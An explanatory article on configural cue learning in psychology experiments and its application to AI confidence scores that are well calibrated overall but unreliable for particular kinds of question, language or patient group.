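# Configural cue learning and AI confidence that is reliable only for some kinds of case

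## When one cue changes what another cue is worth

Configural cue learning is learning from experience that the meaning of one piece of information depends on another. Psychologists have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, usually by having students diagnose imaginary patients. People who use AI now face the same problem. Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to an answer, but the score may be a good guide to whether the answer is right only for some kinds of question. A user who wants to rely on the score has to learn which kinds those are.

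Most of this research uses a laboratory task called multiple-cue probability learning. A participant sees one or more cues, such as the results of medical tests, and uses them to predict an outcome (the criterion), such as which disease the patient has. The cues predict the criterion imperfectly, so no rule gets every case right. After each prediction, the participant is told the true outcome, which is called outcome feedback. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) dates the first experiment of this type to 1955 and lists 315 publications in the field.

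Edgell, Harbison and colleagues, in *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, ran a typical version. Each patient's symptoms appeared on a screen as the colour, shape and size of a geometric figure. The participant pressed a button for "flu 1" or "flu 2", and the correct diagnosis appeared about a third of a second later. Each participant saw 400 patients. In every block of 80, each pattern of symptoms went with each flu in exactly the intended proportion. The instructions included a warning that patients with identical symptoms might have different flus.

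The cues and outcomes in this version are categories. Kruschke and Johansen (1999), in *A model of probabilistic category learning*, describe such cues as "partially valid indicators of categorical outcomes". Other experiments use quantities, but with categories a table of four numbers can show the whole structure of a task.

### The flu example

Cue validity is how strongly a cue's value is related to the criterion. Configural information exists when the value of one cue changes the validity of another. The first cue is called a moderator.

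Edgell and colleagues illustrate this with two cues that each have two values. The two flus are equally common, and so are the four combinations of cue values. Each entry below is the probability that the patient has flu 1.

| | Cue 2 = 1 | Cue 2 = 2 | Ignoring cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 = 1 | .9 | .5 | .7 |
| Cue 1 = 2 | .1 | .5 | .3 |
| Ignoring cue 1 | .5 | .5 | .5 |

Taken alone, cue 1 is a .7/.3 cue, meaning that 70 percent of patients with its first value have flu 1, against 30 percent of patients with its second. Cue 2 alone doesn't help with the diagnosis, because flu 1 is equally likely whichever value it takes. Yet cue 2 determines how far to trust cue 1. When cue 2 has value 1, cue 1 is a .9/.1 cue, and when cue 2 has value 2, cue 1 is a .5/.5 cue, no better than chance. A physician who tested each cue separately and discarded those that didn't predict the flu would discard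 cue 2, and then couldn't tell which diagnoses based on cue 1 were reliable and which were guesses.

### Measuring validity and use

Readers who know the analysis of variance will recognise an interaction here, and the standard measure of configural information comes straight from that method. Write P(i, j) for the probability of flu 1 when cue 1 has value i and cue 2 has value j. Then

P(i, j) = μ + α(i) + β(j) + γ(i, j)

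where μ is the base rate, α is the contribution of cue 1, β that of cue 2, and γ whatever is left over for the combination. The terms of each kind must sum to zero over either cue. With two values per cue, all the α terms then have the same size and differ only in sign, and the same goes for β and γ, so one number describes each. Writing p₁₂ for the cell where cue 1 is 1 and cue 2 is 2, and so on:

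- α = (p₁₁ + p₁₂ − p₂₁ − p₂₂) / 4
- β = (p₁₁ − p₁₂ + p₂₁ − p₂₂) / 4
- γ = (p₁₁ − p₁₂ − p₂₁ + p₂₂) / 4

For the flu table, α = (.9 + .5 − .1 − .5) / 4 = .2. The same arithmetic gives β = 0 and γ = .2. A .7/.3 cue has a validity of .2 because its two values raise or lower the probability by .2 from a base rate of .5. Validities range from 0 for an irrelevant cue to .5 for a cue that predicts the outcome perfectly.

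Among patients whose cue 2 is 1, the validity of cue 1 is α + γ, which is .4 here. Among the others, it is α − γ, which is 0 here. So α is the average of the two validities, and γ is half the difference between them.

The same formula can measure how a learner uses the cues. Replacing the probability of flu 1 in each cell with the proportion of times the learner answered "flu 1" there turns the three numbers into utilization weights, which measure how much the responses depend on cue 1, cue 2 and their combination. Suppose a learner answers "flu 1" for 80 percent of patients when both cues are 1, 60 percent when cue 1 is 1 and cue 2 is 2, 20 percent when cue 1 is 2 and cue 2 is 1, and 40 percent when both are 2. The weights are .2, 0 and .1. This learner relies on cue 1 exactly as much as its average validity warrants and has learned half of the interaction. A learner who relied on cue 1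 to the same extent but had never noticed cue 2 would answer "flu 1" at rates of .7, .7, .3 and .3, giving weights of .2, 0 and 0. A negative weight means the learner uses the information backwards.

Edgell, Neace and colleagues note in *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment* that people in these tasks tend to spread their answers roughly in line with the probabilities, so it makes sense to compare weights with validities. A weight does not measure accuracy, though. A learner who always answered "flu 1" when cue 1 was 1 and "flu 2" otherwise would have a weight of .5 on cue 1, far above its validity, and would be right as often as anyone can be in the flu example.

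### Weakened, erased and reversed validity

A moderator can weaken another cue, make it uninformative or reverse its meaning. In every row of the table below, cue 1 is a .9/.1 cue when cue 2 is 1. The rows differ only in cue 1's validity when cue 2 takes its other value. Cue 2 alone has no validity in any row. The last two columns give the share of patients the best possible rule would diagnose correctly.

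| Effect on cue 1 | Cue 1 when cue 2 = 2 | α | γ | Best accuracy, cue 1 only | Best accuracy, both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | .7/.3 | .3 | .1 | 80% | 80% |
| Erased | .5/.5 | .2 | .2 | 70% | 70% |
| Partly reversed | .3/.7 | .1 | .3 | 60% | 80% |
| Fully reversed | .1/.9 | 0 | .4 | 50% | 90% |

The form depends on whether α or γ is larger. When γ is smaller, cue 1 has the same direction in every setting. When the two are equal, cue 1 is uninformative in one setting, and when γ is larger, its direction reverses between settings. In the fully reversed case, neither cue has any validity alone, and only their combination is informative.

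In the first two rows, knowing about the interaction does not improve accuracy in a forced choice between two flus, because cue 1 never points to the less likely flu. That knowledge does help the learner judge how likely the diagnosis is to be right, which matters when there is a third option, such as ordering another test. A learner rewarded only for correct diagnoses therefore has little reason to discover this kind of moderator.

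Experts can read the same cue in opposite ways depending on another cue. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), two stockbrokers rated 128 invented companies. One of them treated a high dividend yield as a good sign when profit margins were falling and as a bad sign when they were rising. Asked why, the broker said that a high yield compensates for poor earnings prospects, whereas a growing company that pays out a lot is probably investing too little in growth.

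### Patterns that resemble an interaction

Several other patterns are easy to mistake for configural information. One is a curved relation between a single cue and the criterion. Take body temperature as a predictor of illness, with the ward as the second cue:

| Probability of illness | Low | Normal | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | .7 | .2 | .7 |
| Ward 2 | .7 | .2 | .7 |

A rise in temperature is a good sign below normal and a bad sign above it, but this holds in every ward, so there is no interaction. People can learn curves like this. In a 1965 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Kenneth Hammond and David Summers gave 30 people one cue with a straight-line relation to the criterion and one with a curved relation, and the participants got better at using the curved one. But a curve can look like an interaction when the settings cover different parts of it. If ward 1 admits only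 patients with low or normal temperatures and ward 2 only those with normal or high ones, a higher temperature seems to be a good sign in ward 1 and a bad sign in ward 2, though one curve describes both.

Correlated cues are another source of confusion. Edgell and colleagues used pairs of .7/.3 cues that simply add: the probability of one disease is .9 when both cues favour it, .5 when they conflict and .1 when both count against it. That gives α = .2, β = .2 and γ = 0. Now let the cues agree in most patients:

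| Cue 1, cue 2 | Share of patients | Probability of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | .9 |
| 1, 2 | 10% | .5 |
| 2, 1 | 10% | .5 |
| 2, 2 | 40% | .1 |

Seen alone, cue 1 now looks like an .82/.18 cue because it is correlated with cue 2. Within either value of cue 2, its effect is unchanged, and γ is still 0. Correlation concerns how often the patterns occur, whereas configural information concerns what happens within each pattern.

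There is an exception in which the cues really do interact. Dracup observes that when the relation between the cues differs between outcome groups, the best decision rule has to include products of the cues. Suppose the two cues match in 80 percent of flu 1 patients and in 20 percent of flu 2 patients, with both flus equally common and both values of each cue equally common in each flu. A match then means flu 1 with probability .8, and a mismatch means flu 1 with probability .2. Neither cue has any validity alone, and γ is .3. The cues are uncorrelated across all patients, so an overall correlation would not reveal the interaction.

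The last pattern is a context that only shifts the base rate.

| Probability of flu 1 | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 = 1 | .8 | .6 |
| Cue 1 = 2 | .4 | .2 |

Flu 1 is more common in clinic A, and a physician should allow for that. But cue 1 makes a difference of .4 in both clinics, so α = .2, β = .1 and γ = 0.

This distinction is less clean than the table suggests. A test might come back positive in 70 percent of flu 1 patients and 30 percent of flu 2 patients. Where the flus are equally common, it is a .7/.3 cue. In a clinic where flu 1 accounts for 21 of every 22 patients, Bayes' rule makes flu 1 .98 likely after a positive result and .90 likely after a negative one. The validity of the test has dropped from .2 to .04, which is an interaction under the formula, even though the test behaves the same within each group of patients. There is no interaction in odds, because the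 ratio of the odds of flu 1 after a positive result to the odds after a negative one is the same in both places. Validity can therefore weaken just because probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but this cannot explain erased or reversed validity, since equal probabilities have equal odds and a reversed order stays reversed on either scale.

### The search for configural judges

Researchers began studying interactions between cues because of an argument about clinical judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl suggested that clinicians might be able to combine cues configurally, and that this could help their judgment beat a simple mechanical formula. The idea fitted a common view of expertise. Ganzach describes this view as holding that novices follow simple linear strategies, while experts let the weight of a cue vary.

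Meehl chose a test case that should have favoured the clinicians. Users of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire scored on several scales, believed that the profiles of psychotic and neurotic patients differed in a "highly configural" way. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate 861 profiles. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, later fitted a weighted sum of 11 scale scores to each clinician's ratings and compared the sum's accuracy with the clinician's. A weighted sum contains no interactions, so it should have been less accurate if configural reading helped the clinicians much. It was slightly more accurate. The typical clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical sum correlated .31.

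A weighted sum also removes a clinician's inconsistency, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, which cancels most of the inconsistency, the average did slightly better than its own linear model, .35 against .33. The clinicians seem to have had a little valid nonlinear skill, configural or curved, but individually to have lost more through inconsistency than they gained from that skill.

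For a long time, statistical methods did no better. Goldberg's 1969 review, *The Search for Configural Relationships in Personality Assessment*, found that none of the more elaborate procedures predicted new cases better than a simple linear function. Ganzach's *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (1998) reported a small improvement from adding the spread among related scales, so that one very high score counted for more than two moderate ones. The correlation with the diagnosis rose from .44 to .46 in one set of patients and from .41 to .45 in another.

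How configural the experts are depends partly on the measure. Interactions accounted for only 7 and 5 percent of the variance in the ratings of Slovic's two brokers, but for 27 and 19 percent of the total when Slovic added up the sizes of the effects. The companies were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the interactions in the brokers' ratings were correct.

I would not be a fair reading of this record to conclude that interactions are rare.

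A linear formula still predicts well when one cue weakens or erases another's validity, because the affected cue keeps a respectable average validity and never points the wrong way. Ganzach credits Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan with the general argument that nonlinear terms add little as long as each cue keeps its direction, even when the true relation is nonlinear. In real diagnoses, researchers also don't know which interactions exist. In the laboratory, the experimenter builds the interaction in, which may be why Edgell and colleagues call the results with real experts mixed and the work with untrained students very fruitful.

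### From flu to AI confidence

The same task can be applied to AI. Cue 1 becomes the AI's confidence score, the criterion becomes whether its answer is correct, and cue 2, the moderator, becomes the kind of case, such as the subject of a question or the type of image. In the formula, β now measures how much more often the AI is right on one kind of case than on the other, and γ measures how much more strongly its confidence predicts a correct answer on that kind.

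If the flu numbers applied to an AI that gives high or low confidence scores, a high score would mean a 90 percent chance of a correct answer on the first kind of case and a 50 percent chance on the second. A user who ignored the kind of case would learn that high-scoring answers are right 70 percent of the time. Unlike the participants, who had to press one of two buttons, this user could also check an answer some other way. If an answer were worth accepting only when it was at least 80 percent likely to be right, the user would check every high-scoring answer, even on the first kind of case, where accepting it would be safe. If 60 percent were enough, the user would accept every high-scoring answer, and half of those on the second kind of case would be wrong.

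## AI confidence that is reliable for some kinds of case and not others

An AI's confidence scores are calibrated overall if, among all the cases given a score of p percent, the AI is right on p percent. Because this is an average over all those cases, the scores can still be badly miscalibrated for one kind of case, such as questions in one language. Calibration within a group is stricter because it requires the same match among cases of one kind. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many specified groups as well as overall.

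### How the average hides a problem

Suppose an AI answers 2,000 questions, half with 90 percent confidence and half with 60 percent confidence. One type of question makes up 10 percent of each half, and the AI gets 60 percent of those right in both halves.

| Correct answers | Score of 90% | Score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 840 of 900 (93.3%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| Minority type | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
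| All questions | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

The bottom row shows perfect overall calibration. On the minority type, though, the score carries no information about correctness: an answer given with 90 percent confidence is no more likely to be right than one given with 60 percent. The minority type is therefore an unreliable case type, meaning one where the AI's confidence is a worse guide to correctness than it is overall.

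The problem stays hidden because the errors for the two types cancel out. Among answers with a score of 90 percent, the 100 questions of the minority type have 30 fewer correct answers than the score implies, and the 900 ordinary questions have 30 more. Those 30 extra answers are only 3.3 percent of the ordinary questions, so the score looks accurate for them too. Rarer types are even easier to miss. If the type made up 1 percent of cases, a surplus of 0.3 percentage points in the other cases would cancel the same 30-point shortfall.

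Within a group of cases, a calibrated score can even fall as the true probability rises. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this with the user's own confidence as the moderator. Among cases about which the user feels equally sure, a perfectly calibrated score need not rise with the true probability. A user who sensibly trusts higher scores more then can't make the best possible decisions.

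Calibration within a group doesn't guarantee a useful score either. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, an AI that gave every answer the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, would have no calibration error but wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the AI in the example had given all 200 minority questions a score of 60 percent, the score still wouldn't have shown which of those answers were right. But it would have matched the AI's accuracy on those questions, so a user could have read a 60 percent score as a 60 percent chance of being right without knowing the question's type.

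### Level differences and slope differences

A simple formula separates two ways in which a type can be unreliable:

log-odds(correct) = b + w × log-odds(score)

The log-odds of an event is the natural logarithm of its odds. It is 0 for a probability of 50 percent, 0.41 for 60 percent and 2.20 for 90 percent. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) use log-odds to describe how a person converts an AI's score into a belief about whether the AI is right. The log-odds of the belief equals b + w × the log-odds of the score, where b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to confidence. The same formula can describe how often the AI is actually right, with separate values of b and w for each type of case. A perfectly calibrated score has b = 0 and w = 1.

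If only b is lower for one type, the AI is less accurate on that type at every score, but a rise in the score is still as informative as it is for other types. This is a level difference, and a user can handle it by learning that the AI is worse on this type and marking down every score accordingly. The type and the score act as two cues whose effects add together.

When w is lower, the same rise in the score goes with a smaller rise in accuracy. At w = 0 the score does not predict accuracy, and below 0 higher scores go with lower accuracy. Because this slope differs between types of case, lowering every score by a fixed amount cannot correct for it. The user needs configural learning, which here means learning to interpret the score differently for each type of case.

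The example contains both. The value of w is 1.25 for ordinary questions and 0 for the minority type. The AI is also less accurate on the minority type, answering 60 percent correctly compared with 76.7 percent of ordinary questions. In the notation of the flu example, β (the level) and γ (the slope) are both .083.

Taken alone, b would give the opposite impression about accuracy, since it is −0.10 for ordinary questions and 0.41 for the minority type. This happens because b describes accuracy at a score of 50 percent, which this AI never gives. When slopes differ, the gap in accuracy varies with the score. Here it is zero at 60 percent and 33 points at 90 percent. Average accuracy over the scores the AI actually gives is a safer measure of level.

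A user who learned only the AI's overall accuracy on the minority type of question would still misjudge its accuracy at each confidence score. Across all questions, accuracy is 30 percentage points higher at a score of 90 percent than at a score of 60 percent. A user who knew this, and knew that the AI gets 60 percent of the minority type right, would expect it to get about 45 percent of that type right at the lower score and 75 percent at the higher one. Its actual accuracy on that type is 60 percent at both scores.

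If the AI instead gets 75 percent of the minority type right at both scores, and we adjust the ordinary questions to keep the totals the same, only the slope difference remains.

| Correct answers | Score of 90% | Score of 60% | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 825 of 900 (91.7%) | 525 of 900 (58.3%) | 75% |
| Minority type | 75 of 100 (75%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | 75% |
| All questions | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 75% |

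Now β is 0 and γ is still .083. A user who tallied how often the AI was right on each type of question would find no difference between the types. But a user who took the scores at face value would trust the AI too much on minority questions with high scores and too little on minority questions with low scores.

### Percentages or log-odds

The flu test that lost validity where flu 1 was very common interacted with the clinic in percentages but not in odds, and the same can happen with an AI's score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built an artificial dataset with three clusters of cases. In one cluster the score was accurate, and in the other two the true log-odds were 1 lower or 1 higher than the score implied. The formula describes this as a pure level difference, with b equal to −1, 0 or 1 and w equal to 1 throughout. In percentages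 it looks like an interaction:

| Cluster | Accuracy at a score of 60% | Accuracy at a score of 90% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −1 | 36% | 77% | 41 points |
| b = 0 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| b = 1 | 80% | 96% | 16 points |

Log-odds are often the more helpful scale for a user deciding which answers to accept. Someone who wants answers that are at least 90 percent likely to be right can require a higher score, about 96 percent, in the first cluster. This level adjustment would not work for the minority type in the 2,000-case example, where no score identifies the better answers.

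The scale also matters for the altered example, where the two types have equal accuracy in percentages, but averaging the log-odds at the two scores would put ordinary questions slightly ahead.

### What the usual measurements can show

Researchers rarely report b and w. Most report calibration error, the average gap between the score and the actual accuracy. Both kinds of difference increase this error, so readers can't use it to distinguish them.

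Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 50 percent. In the original 2,000-case example, AUROC is 73 percent for ordinary questions, 50 percent for the minority type and 70 percent overall. A low AUROC on one type may therefore indicate a slope difference but doesn't prove one, because AUROC also falls when the scores within a type are bunched together. If all the questions of one type are about equally hard, the AI may correctly give them similar scores, which do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

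### Types that users can see

Some of the best evidence concerns language, which users will almost always notice. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 leading open-weight decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer so that software can act on it. The models answered matching questions in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, while confidence fell by only 1.8. The researchers then set a confidence cutoff for each model so that English answers above it were right 95 percent of the time. Tamil answers above the same cutoff were right 90 percent of the time, which is twice the error rate.

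Much of this looks like a level difference, but probably not all of it, because AUROC was also lower in Tamil (85.3 percent, against 89.5 percent for English). Raising the cutoff could restore 95 percent accuracy, but would mean accepting only 60 percent of Tamil answers, compared with 85 percent of English ones.

"Tamil" may also be too broad a category to learn about. Overconfidence grew much more on knowledge questions than on reasoning tasks, where confidence fell about as much as accuracy. The loss of accuracy in Tamil also varied by model, so what a user learned about one model could be quite wrong for another. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7.

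*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gaps in smaller models. On a translated exam, LLaMA3's calibration error was 4.6 percent in English and averaged 23.1 percent in other languages. Its AUROC dropped from 80.4 to 64.1 percent, and all eight model families in the study had a lower AUROC outside English. LLaMA3's confidence scores outside English were too low, even though it answered far fewer questions correctly (41 percent against 61 in English). A user who marked down those scores because the AI was less accurate in other languages would have made the mismatch bigger, so knowing that accuracy is lower on one type of case isn't enough to determine which way to adjust.

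Slope also differs between subjects. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 language models to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on applied and professional subjects, such as law and accounting (average AUROC 75 percent), than on natural science and formal reasoning (about 66 percent). Yet the models were least accurate on the applied subjects, so lower accuracy on a subject did not mean that confidence was less informative there.

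Users can't learn much from these averages about the particular model they are using. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 71.2 percent overall, but 88.9 percent on applied subjects and 48.5 percent on natural science. However, when Cacioli split the questions in half at random, a model's pattern across subjects in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other. Half of the estimates for a single model and subject group were based on 20 errors or fewer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) provides some support for the overall ranking. It tested four models on trivia questions, and confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four.

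*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 exam questions from each of 20 medical specialties. Average calibration error ranged from 4.1 percent for skin conditions to 14.1 percent for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of that range is probably due to chance, since it compares the best and worst of 20 specialties, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The study doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether the slope also differed between specialties.

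### Types that are visible but unmarked

Sometimes the user can see the relevant information, but nothing marks it as relevant. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to each of 2,364 medical exam questions. They measured the model's confidence by how consistently it chose the same option when asked each question ten times.

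Adding the sentence "The patient identifies as homosexual" lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 3.1 points but its confidence by only 0.1. OpenBioLLM-70B lost 7.2 points of accuracy and 5.5 of confidence. GPT-5.1 lost about 1.3 points of each, but on open-ended questions it lost 3.8 points of accuracy and 2.3 of confidence. Across the nine models, the change in AUROC on the multiple-choice questions ranged from −3.2 to +1.1 points, so for most of them the effect was closer to a small difference in level than to a change in slope. A doctor would read the added sentence but would have little reason to connect it with the reliability of the AI's score.

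Medical risk models raise the same issue, although they predict illness or death rather than whether an answer is correct. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* compares two versions of a model for women who have annual screening. Without race and ethnicity as inputs, the model predicted 61 percent of the number of advanced cancers that occurred among Black women and 128 percent of the number that occurred among Asian women. With those inputs, predictions matched outcomes on average in both groups, as one would expect from a level difference.

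The evidence on age is harder to interpret. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* gives an AUROC of 95.5 percent for patients aged 18 to 49 and 85.3 percent for those aged 80 or over. The model's score may be less informative for older patients, or those patients may be more alike in their risk, which would make them harder to rank.

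*Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, a study of warfarin dosing, provides a clearer case of uncertainty estimates going wrong without a loss of accuracy. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose varies between patients. One method attached a range to each predicted dose, and these ranges were supposed to contain the correct dose for 90 percent of patients. They came close to that target overall, but fell 20 to 30 percentage points short for the smallest groups of patients with labels that probably indicate Black patients. The predicted doses were about as accurate for Black patients as for others, so checking for worse predictions would not have revealed the problem. The exact shortfalls are uncertain because the groups were so small.

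Not every model has this problem with every grouping. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* describes a model whose average predictions matched the observed rates for Black and White patients and for men and women.

Users can also only partly tell from reading a question how hard it is for the AI. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), every main model tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, was overconfident. These models got only 16 to 29 percent of the questions right. They were not consistently overconfident on easier tests.

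### Types hidden from the user

Other types of case where confidence is unreliable have no name, but they can still be common. After working with artificial data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested 12 language models on four real datasets. For each of the 48 combinations, they trained an algorithm to find groups of similar inputs on which confidence was consistently too high or too low. Some models were about equally overconfident across inputs. But in 18 combinations, calibration error was at least 6 points higher in the worst group than overall, and that group contained an average of 41 percent of the test cases.

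These groups didn't have to match any label in the data. In one test, the model Qwen3-8B predicted which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. The dataset came divided into questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, but looking at each part separately missed much of what the algorithm found.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, searched medical data in a similar way. They grouped patients by the combination of features that best predicted the outcome, then checked the predictions on a separate set of patients. One score they examined, APACHE IVa, is used in intensive care units to predict deaths. In a low-risk group containing half of the stays with a prediction, it predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred, but they found no error in a moderate-risk group. Two chest X-ray classifiers had no detectable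 error overall, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

Both methods look for groups in which predictions are too high or too low on average. They are therefore better at finding hidden level differences than hidden slope differences, which could be present even in a group with no average error. Even a hidden level difference is hard for users to correct for, because they can't learn to mark down the AI's score on a type of case they have no way of recognising.

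## What learning experiments show about cue interactions

People can learn an interaction between cues from outcome feedback alone. In most experiments, though, they rely on it less than on a single cue of the same validity, and they may hardly use it when the cues appear as separate pieces of text.

### Evidence that people can learn interactions

Early experiments seemed to show that people only add cues together. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer suspected that the experiments gave this result because their tasks were additive. In a 1969 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Brehmer compared how 40 undergraduates learned additive and configural relations, and found that they learned configural relations when the task contained them.

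Four years later, Stephen Edgell and John Castellan reported the same for cues with only two values each. Their 198 undergraduates learned to use a combination of two cues when only the combination predicted the outcome, and also when one or both cues were informative alone. Edgell and colleagues also credit a 1972 paper by William Estes with early evidence.

In 1978 Edgell reanalysed the data using utilization weights. According to Holzworth's summary, the whole effect came from participants using the combination correctly, and how much they used it was unrelated to how much they used the single cues. A new experiment with 145 women suggested that people respond partly to single cues and partly to whole patterns, rather than just memorising an answer for each pattern.

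Whether an interaction is harder to learn than a single cue depends on what else predicts the answer. In a 1973 dissertation that Holzworth also summarises, Warren Thorngate had participants predict whether a married or single man or woman would answer yes to a question. When the answer depended only on the combination of sex and marital status, participants learned the combination almost as fast as others learned a rule about one characteristic. When the answer also depended on one characteristic by itself, participants learned the combination more slowly.

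Thorngate's explanation was that people who haven't yet learned about one kind of person guess from similar kinds. The slower task more closely resembles AI confidence, which usually has some validity on average. If Thorngate is right, a user with little experience of one type of question will assume that the confidence score works there as it does elsewhere.

### How much of an interaction people use

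The flu experiment by Edgell and colleagues can be used to compare a single cue directly with an interaction of equal validity. They randomly assigned 181 students to three conditions. In two conditions, one cue (the figure's colour or its shape) was a .9/.1 cue at one size and uninformative at the other. That cue and its combination with size each had a validity of .2, and the remaining cue was irrelevant.

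The weights below come from the last 80 of the 400 patients, after learning had levelled off. The last two columns, calculated from the weights, show how many percentage points more often participants answered "flu 1" for one value of the cue than for the other.

| | Weight on cue | Weight on combination | Effect of cue where informative | Effect of cue where worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True validity | .20 | .20 | 80 points | 0 points |
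| Colour relevant | .21 | .04 | 50 points | 34 points |
| Shape relevant | .11 | .07 | 36 points | 8 points |

The participants who needed colour relied on it about as much as its average validity warranted, but they barely adjusted for size. Colour shifted their answers by 34 points even at the size where it was uninformative. The participants who needed shape came closer to ignoring it where it was uninformative, partly because they relied on it less in all cases.

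Some of the significance tests in the manuscript look misprinted, since the same t values appear for comparisons of quite different sizes. But a second experiment, with 407 students, gave similar weights. The weights averaged .16 for the cue and .07 for the combination across the experiment's six conditions of this kind.

These group averages can hide large differences between learners. A mean weight of .04 could result if everyone learned a fifth of the interaction, or if one person in five learned all of it and the rest learned none. The manuscript doesn't give individual weights, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

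### A cue that signals which other cue matters

In the third condition, the size of the figure determined which of the other two cues to use. At one size, colour was a .9/.1 cue and shape was worthless, and at the other size it was the reverse. Edgell and colleagues call a cue like size a configural indicator. They expected people to find such a cue natural to use, because physicians often use one symptom to decide which other symptom to ask about or which test to run.

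People did better on this task even though it contains two interactions. The weights were .16 for colour and for shape, and .11 for each cue's combination with size. In the second experiment, Edgell and colleagues used colour, shape and size in turn as the indicator. The combination had a higher weight than in the simpler tasks in all six comparisons, averaging .12 against .07, and five of the differences were statistically significant.

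Familiarity is one possible reason, but the feedback also gave participants a stronger incentive to learn. With a configural indicator, the best rule that ignores size gets 70 percent of diagnoses right, while the best rule that uses it gets 90 percent. In the two simpler conditions, the best possible accuracy is 70 percent whether or not the rule uses size. The participants' average weights imply that they got about 72 percent right with the configural indicator, slightly above the best expected accuracy without using size.

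A person using an AI's confidence score is usually in the simpler situation, where the score is uninformative for some types of case and nothing replaces it. This could change if the user has another good source of information for those cases, such as their own expertise. They could then use the type of case to decide whether to rely on the AI's confidence or their own judgment, and learning to do so would help them get more answers right.

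### One figure or separate symptoms

Edgell and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with 96 students, replacing the figure with three symptoms described in words: a stuffy or runny nose, diarrhoea or constipation, and fever or chills. The probabilities and the 400 rounds of feedback stayed the same.

| | Weight on cue: figure | Weight on cue: words | Weight on combination: figure | Weight on combination: words |
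|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cue 1 relevant | .21 | .08 | .04 | .00 |
| Only cue 2 relevant | .11 | .13 | .07 | .03 |
| Cue 3 as indicator: cue 1 | .16 | .06 | .11 | .00 |
| Cue 3 as indicator: cue 2 | .16 | .15 | .11 | .03 |

With words instead of the figure, participants hardly used the combination, and the advantage of a configural indicator almost disappeared. In the indicator condition, the average weights imply an accuracy of about 60 percent with words, compared with 72 percent with the figure. The potential gain from learning the interaction was as large as before, so that incentive was evidently not enough.

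Poor learning overall explains some of this. Participants hardly used the nose symptom in any condition, so there was less for an interaction to modify. But they used cue 2 (diarrhoea or constipation) about as much as other participants had used shape, and still used its combination with cue 3 less than half as much.

The two versions differed in more than layout. Participants could bring existing beliefs about flu to the real symptoms, but not to the colours and shapes. They also used the second symptom much more than the first, and Edgell and colleagues suspect that this imbalance interfered with learning the combinations.

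In *Separable and unitary stimuli in nonmetric multiple-cue probability learning*, Edgell and Morrissey (1992) compared cues that form a single whole with cues that stay separate. When two cues were each informative alone and their combination added information, the display made no difference. In a harder task, one cue was informative alone and the rest of the information lay in the combination of two others. People used that combination more when the cues formed a whole, but used the single cue equally in both displays.

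Some unified displays help because combining the cues creates a new visible property, as a rectangle's height and width create its area. People can then learn about that property as if it were a single cue. Edgell and Morrissey found a benefit even without such a property. The cues also do not have to blend perceptually. In their experiments on salience, Edgell and colleagues describe colour, shape and size as highly separable, although all three belong to one figure.

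A confidence score shown as a percentage beside a description of a case is more like the separate symptoms than the figure, because the user reads the score in one place and works out the type of case from text in another. If the comparison holds, a user who sees hundreds of cases with feedback could learn how reliable the score is on average but very little about which kinds of case it fails on.

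The comparison is loose, though, because neither value of a symptom such as "stuffy nose" obviously suggests flu 1 over flu 2, whereas a user knows from the start that high confidence is supposed to mean a better chance of being right. That should make the score itself easier to use. In two 1986 experiments that Holzworth summarises, Janet Sniezek found that people learned more about a task when the names of the cues implied their true relation to the outcome.

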